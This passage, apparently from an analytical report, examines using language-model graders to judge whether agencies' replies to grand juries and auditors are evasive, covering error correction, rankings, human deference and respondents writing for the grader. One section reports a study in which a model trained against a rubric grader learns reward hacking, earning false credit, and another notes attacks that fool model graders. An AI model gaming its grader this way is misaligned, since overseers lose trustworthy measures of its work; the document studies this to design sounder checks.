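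The follow-up summary overstates Novato's progress, however. It lists the city's deficit plan among the recommendations "either partially or substantially implemented", but the detailed update says the city had not designed the plan. Anyone who uses such follow-ups as reference labels for implementation should also read the detailed updates.

The jurors asked again for the quarterly reports, this time by 30 September 2024. The District Attorney again promised the reports after a consultant finished studying the office, but gave no date. The Board of Supervisors, which had earlier said the recommendation would be implemented, now said it required further analysis. The next Marin County Civil Grand Jury recorded both answers and noted the missing date. A grader given only the latest letters would miss the Board's change of position, but software that stored each year's position could flag it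 without any outside evidence.

### Status reports written by the respondents

Marin's follow-up took interviews and months of work. Many public trackers take less work because respondents report their own progress. San Francisco's tracker sorts grand jury recommendations into four groups: fully implemented, still in progress, requiring further study, and abandoned as no longer relevant or feasible. The San Francisco Office of the Controller's *Status of Civil Grand Jury Recommendations* explains that staff copy the responses word for word from departments' submissions, so "fully implemented" means that the department says it is. The exact wording does make it easier to compare one year's statement with the next. But the Controller follows up only the three most recent juries' recommendations, so a slow project can drop out of the tracker before anyone learns how it ended.

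The Sonoma County Civil Grand Jury also asked agencies for updates on old promises, and reported that most had been fulfilled. Some of the updates don't support that. An earlier jury had recommended that the Sheriff reconsider the markup on goods sold to jail inmates and bring prices into line with those at grocery stores. In the update, the Sheriff explained how the office chose its supplier and why the supplier's costs had risen, but didn't say that the markup had changed. The report lists the recommendation as fully implemented. A grader could have caught this from the text alone.

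Other Sonoma updates are easy to verify. A rail agency that had promised to hear from its citizens' oversight committee supplied links to recordings of four board meetings and noted the minute when the committee's chair began to speak.

A 2019 law requires US federal agencies to list the public recommendations from their inspectors general and from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that remain open after a year. Agencies must give a timeline for those they accept, justify any refusals, and explain any differences between their list and the auditors' lists. The nonprofit Project On Government Oversight reviewed 19 agencies in *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*. By fiscal year 2022, four met all of the requirements, ten met some and five met none.

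GAO's *Audit Recommendations* (2023) is more favourable. In their budget documents for fiscal year 2024, 20 of 24 agencies listed their open recommendations with status information, and 16 of those also followed the rules for submitting the list. GAO's test was easier because it did not mark agencies down for failing to explain differences between lists. But there was also real progress, as the Departments of Defense, Labor and the Interior all passed GAO's test of content after meeting none of the requirements in POGO's review.

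Even an agency that files on time may reveal very little. GAO found that some agencies described a recommendation only as "open", and others wrote "in progress" without mentioning any action. More than 4,800 of GAO's own recommendations were unimplemented in May 2023, and readers would often have had to ask which ones agencies were acting on.

Comparing the agency's list of open recommendations with the auditor's is a quick check that needs little or no AI. The Department of Health and Human Services counted 454 open recommendations from its inspector general, who counted 486. The department said the rest were addressed to states or grant recipients. The Social Security Administration did better by naming two recommendations it considered closed but its inspector general considered open, and giving both sides' accounts.

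### What a model can add

A language model can help most by reading public records. A county produces thousands of pages of minutes, budgets and policies each year, and a volunteer juror cannot search them all for signs that an institution kept its promise.

The closest test of this skill comes from computer security. Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, compared two organisations' written security policies with 1,007 requirements from a US government catalogue. Their system, PACE, searches the policies for passages relevant to each requirement. A language model then judges whether those passages cover the requirement fully, partly or not at all, and lists anything missing, such as who must review user accounts or how often.

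Two security researchers independently labelled every requirement for both organisations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for one and 0.71 for the other, and then resolved their differences. Against the agreed labels, PACE with Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved F1 scores of 88.5 and 82.3 out of 100. The same model scored about 50 when given the policies without a search step. The best alternative that searched first but assessed in a single step scored 74 and 70. Finding the right passage therefore helped a great deal, and judging separately whether it was sufficient also helped. Newer models handle long documents better, so the search step may matter less now.

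The choice of model also mattered. Four small models that the researchers ran on their own computers scored between 32 and 67. The better models' errors mostly involved partial coverage, which the two researchers also found hardest. For example, a policy that somebody should review accounts "periodically" can look like full coverage even though it doesn't specify who should do the review or when.

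Saha and Shukla emphasise that PACE can show only what an organisation has written down. The IRS's procedure for fixing vulnerabilities might well have earned full marks, even though 14 of 23 items were overdue. To check whether promised action was taken, the software would need to search for records of results, and those records would have to exist in a form it could read.

With that change, a similar method could work for replies to oversight findings:

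1. Split the promise into parts, each with an action and a date. The IRS closed its encryption commitment in July 2019, when the feasibility study was finished, because reviewers overlooked the second half, which was to choose a solution. The IRS did not choose one until February 2023.
2. For each part, state what record would exist if the respondent had done it. For the jail, that is a table of occupancy figures for every month since June.
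3. Search documents dated after the reply, and ignore any that only repeat the promise.
4. Quote the relevant passage and record whether it shows a completed action, shows only a plan or a budget, contradicts the promise, or does not exist.

No known published test has measured how well models check promises to oversight bodies against evidence. *What Have They Done?* would be a good starting point, since it pairs dozens of replies with the jurors' later findings. The test should use only documents that were public by March 2024 and exclude the jury's own report, or the model might find the answers there.

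The riskiest result is a search that finds no evidence a promise was kept. Suppose respondents kept 80 of 100 promises, and public records show 60% of the kept ones. A perfect search of those records would confirm 48 promises and find nothing for the other 52. Calling all 52 broken would be wrong for 32 of them, or 62%. The software should instead report "no public evidence found", and someone should then ask the respondent for the record.

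## Turning grades into totals, rankings and published judgements

Suppose an oversight body runs its grader on 1,000 replies, each treated for simplicity as either evasive or responsive, and the grader flags 300 as evasive. A test against reference labels has shown that the grader flags 90% of evasive replies (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of responsive ones unflagged (its specificity). If 200 of the replies are evasive, the grader correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the 800 responsive replies.

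The body could truthfully call this grader 86% accurate, since it grades 860 of 1,000 replies correctly. But 120 of its 300 flags are wrong. How much those errors matter depends on how the body uses the flags.

| Use | What the body needs | Result with this grader |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what staff read first | High sensitivity | Staff read 300 replies and find 180 evasive ones; a random 300 would contain about 60 |
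| Estimating the total | Known error rates | The raw figure is 30%, but the body can correct it to 20% |
| Ranking agencies | Known error rates for each agency | The order may be wrong if the grader makes more mistakes on some agencies' replies |
| Naming one reply as evasive | Very few false flags | Two accusations in five would be false |

Grading errors do the least harm when grades are used only to choose which replies to read, because a person reads each flagged reply before anyone acts on the flag. *AI for Research* similarly suggests that supervisors first review the police body-camera recordings that a model scores as most likely to contain compliance problems. Staff should still read some unflagged replies, since these include the 20 evasive ones that the grader missed.

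### Correcting a total for the grader's errors

The share of replies that the grader flags, p, includes both correct and false flags. If θ is the true share of evasive replies, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

The first term is the evasive replies that the grader caught, and the second is the responsive replies that it wrongly flagged. Solving for θ gives

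θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade text. They also show that the raw figure overstates the true share when that share is low and understates it when it is high. For this grader the two kinds of error cancel at 60%, so it would overstate evasion in any county where fewer than 60% of replies are evasive.

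The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. If the grader had flagged only 12% of the replies, the corrected share would be −4%. That could be due to chance, or the grader's specificity on these replies could be higher than 0.85. The body should therefore test the grader again before reporting that none of the replies were evasive.

The body also has to estimate the grader's error rates from a sample. Suppose people graded another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same agencies, and judged 40 of them evasive. The grader flagged 36 of those 40 (0.90) and left 136 of the 160 responsive ones unflagged (0.85). Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 27% for the corrected share.

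The 200 human grades alone would have given a narrower interval, 14% to 26%, because correcting for the grader's mistakes added more uncertainty than the 1,000 extra replies removed. Lee and colleagues tested seven models as judges of chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to improve on the same number of human labels used directly, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

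### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method, which statisticians introduced in 2023, usually makes better use of the same human grades. It is called *prediction-powered inference*, and it corrects the average without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

1. Run the grader on all 1,000 replies. It flags 30%.
2. Have people grade a separate random sample of 200. They judge 20% evasive.
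3. Run the grader on the same 200. It flags 60, or 30%, so it is 10 percentage points too high.
4. Subtract those 10 points from the 30% in step 1. The estimate is 20%.

Because it works on averages, the method also suits a three-level scale that scores replies as 0, 1 or 2.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the grader counts:

θ = (share that people judged evasive in the sample) + λ × (share flagged among the 1,000 − share flagged in the sample)

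Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best λ, which is about 0.48 here. The table applies the paper's variance formulas to the example.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flags | 30% | 27–33% |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 20% | 13–27% |
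| The 200 human grades alone | 20% | 14–26% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | 14–26% |
| PPI++ | 20% | 16–24% |

The raw flags give the narrowest interval, six points wide compared with eight for PPI++, but it does not contain the true share because it does not account for the grader's bias.

Prediction-powered inference needs human grades from a sample with the same mix of replies as the current year's. Suppose the body reuses last year's 200 human grades, and the share of evasive replies has since doubled to 40%. The model would flag 45%, and subtracting the 10 points by which it overcounted last year would give 35%. Rogan and Gladen's formula would give the correct 40%, as long as the model's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Having people grade a fresh sample every year avoids the problem.

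### How unequal errors distort a ranking

Suppose two agencies each write evasive replies 20% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of them at both. One agency sends clean text, on which the grader's specificity is 0.95. The other sends scanned letters, and errors in the extracted text lower it to 0.80. The grader then flags

- 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22% of the first agency's replies
- 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 34% of the second agency's replies

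A published ranking would make the second agency look much more evasive than the first, purely because of its scanner. Even if only 10% of the second agency's replies were evasive, the grader would flag 27% of all its replies, and it would still rank below the first agency.

Correcting each agency's figure with its own error rates brings both back to 20%. Using one average specificity of 0.875 for both gives corrected shares of 12% and 28%, which are further apart than the raw ones.

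Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data. Language models judged the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The intervals for both estimates excluded zero, so a reader would have had no sign that the order was wrong.

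Mistral Large, the judge, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler reports a Youden's J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge no better than chance scores 0. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen but put it 14.9 points ahead, about three times the true gap.

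A shared correction can also mislead when values of J are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

A fair ranking needs people to grade replies from every agency. Many agencies send only about twenty replies, which one person can read in under two hours, so the oversight body might as well rank those agencies on human grades alone. A model grader is more useful for agencies that send hundreds.

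### What lawyers and models made of police officers' reasons

The largest relevant test of confidence comes from policing. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio*, an officer who stops someone must be able to give specific facts that make it reasonable to suspect a crime. Officers write down their reasons, and lawyers can later judge whether the text meets that standard. They judge an institution's written account of itself, as a grader of official replies does.

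For *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi obtained records of just over a million stops in a large US city from 2012 to 2023. Under an agreement that followed a lawsuit, the plaintiffs' lawyers had read a random sample of 41,332 records and judged 80.3% of the stops lawful. In one stop that failed their review, the only reason recorded was that a man was "acting suspiciously" in front of a high school.

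Abrams and Choi trained two language models on 80% of the lawyers' decisions and kept 10% for the final test. They compared these models with simpler software, with GPT-5.2 working from detailed legal instructions but no training on the decisions, and with a law student who had received several rounds of feedback.

| Grader | Accuracy | Accuracy on its most confident half | Share it can grade at 95% accuracy |
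|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trained on the decisions | 90.1% | 98.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.2, trained on the decisions | 87.9% | 98.2% | 74.6% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 83.4% | 95.1% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2, instructions only | 81.5% | 92.5% | 17.0% |
| Law student | 77.0% | 93.5% | 41.9% |

Since about 80% of the stops were lawful, a program that called every stop lawful would score about 80%. GPT-5.2 scored barely higher than that and the student scored lower, but both ranked stops by how likely they were to be lawful much better than chance.

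The trained GPT-4.1 agreed with the plaintiffs' lawyers more often than the city's lawyer did. The two sides' lawyers agreed on 87.0% of the 1,311 stops that both read. The model had learned from the plaintiffs' lawyers' decisions, and the two sides had opposing interests in the case, so its higher agreement doesn't show that it is better at judging stops than the city's lawyer.

#### Sending the uncertain cases to people

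GPT-4.1 gives a probability that each stop was lawful. Abrams and Choi used the distance of that probability from 0.5 as a measure of the model's confidence and ranked the stops by it. The model was right on 98.7% of the half with the highest confidence and on 95% of the 85% with the highest confidence. Its overall accuracy was 90.1%, so it must have been right on only about 62% of the remaining 15%.

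Those uncertain cases should go to people. If lawyers read that 15% and the model's other verdicts stood, the overall error rate would fall from 9.9% to about 4.3%. The lawyers also found uncertain cases harder. The two sides agreed on 65.4% of the eighth of stops where the model was least confident, compared with 95.6% of the eighth where it was most confident.

The results were weaker on frisks, where officers must also have reason to think the person is armed. With fewer than 8,000 labelled examples, GPT-4.1 was 80.8% accurate and could reach 95% accuracy on only 43.5% of frisks.

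An oversight body should also be careful with the 95%, which covers both false flags and missed ones. Suppose it accepts the grader's verdicts on 850 replies, and the grader flags 170 of them. About 43 verdicts are wrong, and if half of those are false flags, about one flag in eight is false.

Abrams and Choi then estimated the legality of all the stops, and found that stops of Black people were 1.0 percentage point more likely to be unlawful than stops of white people. They had first checked whether the model's errors differed between groups, which anyone comparing agencies should do, and found no significant difference. But they used only the roughly 4,000 stops held back for testing, probably too few to detect a bias as small as one percentage point.

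### Whether confidence holds on new kinds of reply

No oversight body has 41,000 labelled replies, so most would give a model only instructions, as Abrams and Choi did with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was overconfident, and its accuracy did not rise steadily with its confidence. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that overconfidence is common among models that grade text.

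The problem is worse when no available answer is correct. In a pilot test for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to choose the legal holding that fitted each item, or abstain if none did. When no option was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those choices averaged 0.91. A grader faces a similar task when it has to find a commitment in a reply that contains none.

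*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a confidence threshold works on new material. The system uses JEV, a cheap model that returns a probability for each label, and sends cases to GPT-6 when JEV's confidence is below the threshold. On comparisons of chatbot answers, it sent 31% of cases to GPT-6 and was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 alone. On two new sets of tasks, with thresholds reset using 100 labelled examples from each, it had to send 74% to match GPT-6's accuracy. If people were reviewing the uncertain cases, that increase would more than double their workload.

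Two other results from Li and colleagues are worrying for the grading of official replies. JEV got 7.9% of its confident verdicts wrong when the worse of two answers was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. JEV and two GPT models were also right only 54–56% of the time when they had to spot false statements in text without any reference material, yet their average confidence was above 0.9. A grader could be just as confident about a department's claim to have finished the work, even when nothing in the reply shows whether the claim is true.

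The body can use human-graded replies to set its confidence threshold so that errors among the accepted grades stay below a chosen limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a method that does this with high probability, provided that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. That condition fails if a county replaces its letters with a tick-box form, so people should also check a random sample of the accepted grades. If they check 60 and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 5%.

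### Whether human checkers defer to the grader

A human check before publication removes false flags only if the checkers are willing to overrule the grader. Suppose they review all 300 flags and keep the 180 correct ones. If they remove 90% of the 120 false flags, 12 remain and 6% of the published accusations are wrong. If they remove only half, 60 remain and 25% are wrong.

The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues with online workers suggests that deference can be strong. When workers saw no suggestions, a majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned to a set of quotations. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose 81–87% of them, depending on the display. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. The suggestions also changed the totals, raising the count for one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, from 4 quotations to 19.

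A much smaller test found less deference. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first corrected a model's emotion labels for 40 texts, and later labelled text without seeing the model's output. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. Neither test used auditors.

The extra time seems worthwhile, given the harm a false accusation can do. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators recorded their own judgement before seeing the model's. The model's output was still useful afterwards because it picked up examples that people had overlooked. An oversight body could do the same, and mix in some unflagged replies so that checkers can't assume every reply is suspect.

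### What a published grade should carry

Fiedler recommends stating whether a total is raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, whether the compared groups shared those labels, and how uncertain the result is. The report should also give the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If these are poor or differ between the groups, the claim should be weaker.

A grade on a single reply needs different information, because the respondent and the public have to be able to check it. An entry for the Sheriff's reply might look like this, with invented details:

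| Item | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | "By 30 June the Sheriff should publish monthly jail occupancy figures." |
| Closest passage in the reply | "continues to evaluate its reporting practices" |
| Rule | A reply that leaves the respondent's position unclear is evasive |
| Grade | Evasive |
| Error rate | In this year's test, independent reviewers rejected 6 of 100 evasive grades that had passed the human check |
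| Human check | Two people read the original page and graded it before seeing the grader's result |
| How to contest it | The Department may point to any passage that answers the recommendation; someone who did not grade the reply will decide within 30 days |

The error rate should be calculated from "evasive" grades that have been through the same human check as this one. The grader's overall accuracy of 86% would give the Department almost no information about the chance that this accusation is wrong.

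The Department should see the entry before the public does, since a correction rarely reaches everyone who read the accusation. If the Department points to a sentence that the software lost from the scan, the oversight body should change the grade and check other replies from the same file. If the Department sends a new promise to publish the figures, the original reply is still evasive, but the entry should show the promise and its date beside the grade.

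## How respondents may learn to write for the grader

Publishing a grade gives the respondent a reason to want a better one. Suppose the Sheriff's Department gets an "evasive" grade, and the following year it writes, "The Department will publish monthly occupancy figures from 30 June." That reply is responsive, but there are three possible explanations for it:

- The Department wanted to avoid another bad grade, so it decided to publish the figures.
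- It had planned to publish them all along, and has now described the plan clearly.
- It has no such plan, but has noticed that replies with an action and a date get good grades.

The grader receives the same sentence in each case. A clearer account is useful even if nothing else changes, and even the empty promise has some value, because anyone can show in July that the Department broke it. But if nobody checks, grades across the county could rise every year without any change in its jail.

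Institutions wrote for their reviewers long before language models existed. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them, and keep those procedures only loosely connected to daily work. Lauren Edelman later studied American employers' responses to civil rights law. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which a regulator could easily see whether or not hiring changed. Sociologists call this *symbolic compliance*. A language-model grader could make it easier, because a county lawyer could test ten drafts of a reply on a model in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a grand juror.

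### The theory of strategic classification

Computer scientists call this behaviour *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a jury publishes a rule for accepting applicants, and each applicant may then alter the application with some effort or expense. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, so it uses the number of books to decide admissions. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

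In the model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so an applicant will make any change that costs less than 2 to get in. Suppose each book costs 0.1, and the school wants families that already own more than 50. A family will buy up to 19 books to get in, so the school should require 70. Every family with more than 50 can reach that number for less than 2, and no other family can. The drawback is that a family with 55 books must buy 15 it doesn't need.

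Raising the requirement works here because faking gets harder the further a family is from meeting it. But in a written reply, a department with no plan can write "from 30 June" as easily as one that has the figures ready. Stricter demands on the wording would therefore give every department more to write without showing which ones are honest.

An oversight body also cannot expect software to calculate a scale that nobody can game. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some models of the effort that gaming takes, but proved that in general even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that finding a rule that is merely better than similar ones is also intractable.

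Hardt and colleagues treat every change an applicant makes as unwanted, but an oversight body wants some changes. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) distinguish useful effort from gaming. In their classroom example, a student can study, which improves both test and homework marks, or can cheat on the test and copy the homework. If cheating and copying can earn the same marks with less effort, the teacher can't make studying worthwhile by changing how much the test and homework count.

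In the jail example, suppose the Department would need ten days to publish the figures, one day to write a clear but empty promise, and twelve days to fake figures that would survive comparison with other jail records. If the grader scores only the reply, the Department saves nine days by making the empty promise. If the score also depends on the published figures, writing the promise and faking the figures takes thirteen days, three more than doing the work. But if nobody looks at the figures, the Department can put up a blank page in an hour and no longer has this incentive to do the work.

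Kleinberg and Raghavan also consider scoring rules under which a better result never lowers the score. They prove that if any such rule can bring about the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. An oversight body therefore has little to gain from combining checklist items in more complicated ways, but it needs at least one item that is easier to achieve honestly than to fake. The proof assumes that respondents know the rule and respond perfectly to it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who only partly understand the rule, which is probably closer to the position of a county department.

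### How companies changed their filings

The best field evidence that writers adapt when software reads their work comes from American companies. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed about 325,000 annual and quarterly reports that companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2004 to 2016, when investors increasingly used programs to download and read such reports.

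The researchers counted those downloads from the Commission's server logs, classifying an internet address as a machine if it fetched more than 50 companies' filings in a day. By this measure, machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, or from 39% to 78% of all downloads. The researchers then used downloads of each company's earlier filings to estimate how many machine readers the company could expect for its next filing.

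Companies that expected more machine readers produced files that software could process more easily, for example by marking tables clearly and relying less on separate exhibits. A one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviation increase in machine readability. Other downloads, presumably by people, showed no such relation. This part of the change looks harmless, since it makes the same information easier to extract.

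Companies also changed their wording. Researchers had long measured the tone of financial reports by counting negative words from a general Harvard dictionary. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for finance, which omitted words such as "liability" that are routine in company reports. The list came into wide use in investors' software. If companies were writing for that software, those with many machine readers should have begun to avoid the new list's words after 2011, with no similar change for words on the Harvard list.

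Cao and colleagues found that, after 2011, an extra standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with about one fewer word from the new list per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 16. Use of the Harvard list's words did not fall. Their June 2022 draft suggests that managers replaced words on the new list with synonyms from the Harvard list. The words whose use fell most included "restatement", "misstatement", "omitted" and "late".

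The draft reports a similar change after 2018, when Google released BERT, an early language model that can classify whole sentences. Companies whose investors were more likely to use AI then cut their share of negative sentences more than other companies did.

Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits changed their wording less, presumably because a misleading phrase could be used against them in court. The new word list also became less useful for predicting share returns after 2011, as one would expect if companies had learned to avoid its words, though such signals often weaken once researchers publish them.

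The study has limits as evidence of cause and effect. It did not assign machine readers to companies at random, and large, heavily traded companies attract more of them. Some other change around 2011 might have affected those companies in particular. However, companies with many and few machine readers had followed similar trends until 2011, and the result held after the researchers accounted for events such as restatements and forced departures of chief executives.

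It is harder to say how far the result applies to official replies. Avoiding the word "misstatement" can improve a score based on word counts, but it wouldn't lead a competent language model to grade an evasive reply as responsive. A county department also has no share price to protect, so it may care less about its score than a company does.

### What happens when a writer can practise on the grader

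Companies had to guess how investors' software would react, but an AI model trained against a grader gets a score for every attempt, so it shows what unlimited practice can do. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. A grader scored each answer against a checklist, and the training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Three stronger models not used in the training also scored the answers against the same checklists.

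When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the scores it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. The researchers took the checklist items that the grader newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

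The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The table pairs each with an invented example from the jail.

| The grader's mistake | Share of wrong credits | A reply that might benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36% | "We will publish an occupancy report by 30 June", with no mention of monthly figures |
| Filling in something the text leaves unstated | 35% | "Our new website will launch on 30 June", with no mention of what it will contain |
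| Accepting a related claim as the one required | 29% | "We will publish monthly figures on inmate programs from 30 June" |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger grader, but the two made nearly the same mix of mistakes. An oversight body that switches to a better model should therefore still test it on these three kinds of reply.

When judges compared answers without a checklist, they preferred the original model even to the one trained with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports a similar problem. Answers from a model rewarded for coverage scored 2.6 points lower for conciseness, on a seven-point scale, than those from a model rewarded for precision.

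A respondent that writes one letter a year won't adapt as quickly as a model in training. But a checklist that rewards only what a reply includes could lead departments to write longer letters, and the public would have to read more to find the answer. Poor answers can also earn full marks when a checklist leaves out an essential requirement or states it too loosely, as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes.

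### Length, stock phrases and tone

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that several studies have found that model graders prefer longer text, even when the extra words add nothing. But a grader need not have this fault. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested their company's system for scoring students' answers about how to handle difficult situations. They added different kinds of text to 545 answers and rescored them on a scale from 1 to 5.

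| Text added to each answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about acting respectfully and without judgement | 3.28 |

Students gained nothing by naming the skill, which resembles a department repeating the words of a published scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer without changing the average score. Only the stock sentence raised scores, by a small amount. The developers had designed this system to ignore writing style and were testing their own product, so other graders may be easier to influence. An oversight body can run the same test by adding "The Department values transparency" to replies it has already graded.

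Tone could matter more, because in the tests on executives' answers, Eva-4B often marked direct answers down for hedging. A department graded this way could improve its grade by changing "anticipates publishing" to "will publish", even if it had not yet secured the money. The public would then know less about the department's real position.

Deliberate attacks on model graders can also work, as *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) shows for search results. A person should therefore read any reply that seems written for software.

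### Replies drafted by language models

A respondent can appeal to a grader's preferences without working them out, by having a similar model write the reply. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before AI drafting tools became common and had language models produce new versions. When the models then compared résumés, most of them strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

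*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) examined whether models favour their own writing in particular or model-written text in general. It reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. After accounting for this general preference, a model favoured its own text by only about 2 percentage points, which could be chance. If official replies follow this pattern, a department could improve its grade by drafting with any good model, and the oversight body could not remove the advantage by choosing a grader from another company.

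Self-preference may matter more when graders use checklists. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often graders passed answers that had failed requirements software can verify, such as an instruction to write without commas. On written instructions, most graders were slightly more lenient towards their own answers, but the difference was usually small enough to be due to chance. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models. This may be because a model that overlooks a requirement while writing often overlooks it again while checking.

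Some measures partly reduce self-preference. Xu and colleagues reduced the preference for model-written résumés by 17% to 63%, either by telling the grader to ignore who wrote the text or by adding smaller models to a vote. In Pombal and colleagues' study, a vote among five models from different developers reduced self-preference on written instructions but did not eliminate it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that larger models show less self-preference than smaller ones. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that scores can also change with the author's name on a text, so the software should remove letterheads and any mention of drafting tools before grading.

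These experiments didn't use official replies, but an oversight body could easily run one that did. It would have a model rewrite 100 old replies without changing any commitments, have a person check that the commitments match, and grade both versions. If 12 grades improved and two got worse, departments that draft with a model would have an unfair advantage over a small fire district whose chief writes the letters.

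### Templates and draft checkers

Grand Jury Labs proposes to give California agencies a Word template that lists each finding and recommendation they must answer, with boxes for the answers the law allows. An agency could upload its draft for checking before submitting it to the court. In the mock-up, the checker flags that an agency chose "will implement" for recommendation R1 without giving a target date. The agency's next step is to "Fix the issues, re-upload, iterate until clean".

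A standard reply form would prevent honest mistakes, such as leaving out the reasons and dates that Tuolumne's jurors had to request from the Board of Supervisors. Grand Jury Labs also expects the standard layout to make replies much easier for software to extract. Requiring a date might encourage action, because the person filling in the form has to ask a manager when the work will be done.

The proposed checks cover only formal compliance, so a department with no plan can satisfy them by typing in any date. A missing date may now suggest to the jury that nobody has planned the work, but the jury will lose that clue once a checker makes departments put a date on every promise.

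The Chief Coroner for England and Wales offers a template for replies but no checker. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Response to a Report to Prevent Future Deaths* has spaces for the coroner's concerns, the action taken and any further action proposed. It is meant to encourage direct answers to those concerns, but does not restrict how recipients reply. Because the concerns and actions are on the same form, a reader could more easily notice that a hospital had answered a fault in its records with staff training. But the form has no separate space for a timetable, which the judiciary's guidance requires for proposed action, so a recipient could fill in every box and still leave out the dates.

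Templates seem worth adopting, since they make omissions easier to see and demand little of an honest respondent. The risk of a draft checker depends on how much it reveals. Telling an agency that it forgot to answer R3 does little to help it evade the question, but showing it a draft's responsiveness grade is riskier, because the agency can keep rewriting until the grader makes a mistake. If a grader wrongly passes one evasive draft in ten, and its mistakes are independent, an agency that tries seven evasive drafts has a 52% chance of getting at least one through.

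An agency that can test many drafts of an evasive reply has a greater chance of finding one that the grader wrongly accepts. Drafts of the same evasion will resemble one another, which lowers that chance, but feedback on each draft would raise it. An oversight body could allow unlimited checks for omissions and grade responsiveness only once, after the agency has submitted its reply.

### How much checking makes action worthwhile

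Suppose a department gains 5 units from a good grade. It loses 1 unit by rewording an empty reply until it passes, or 4 by carrying out the recommendation. If the oversight body checks a reply against evidence and finds it empty, the department loses the 5 units it gained and a further 10, perhaps through bad publicity. Let q be the share of replies that the body checks.

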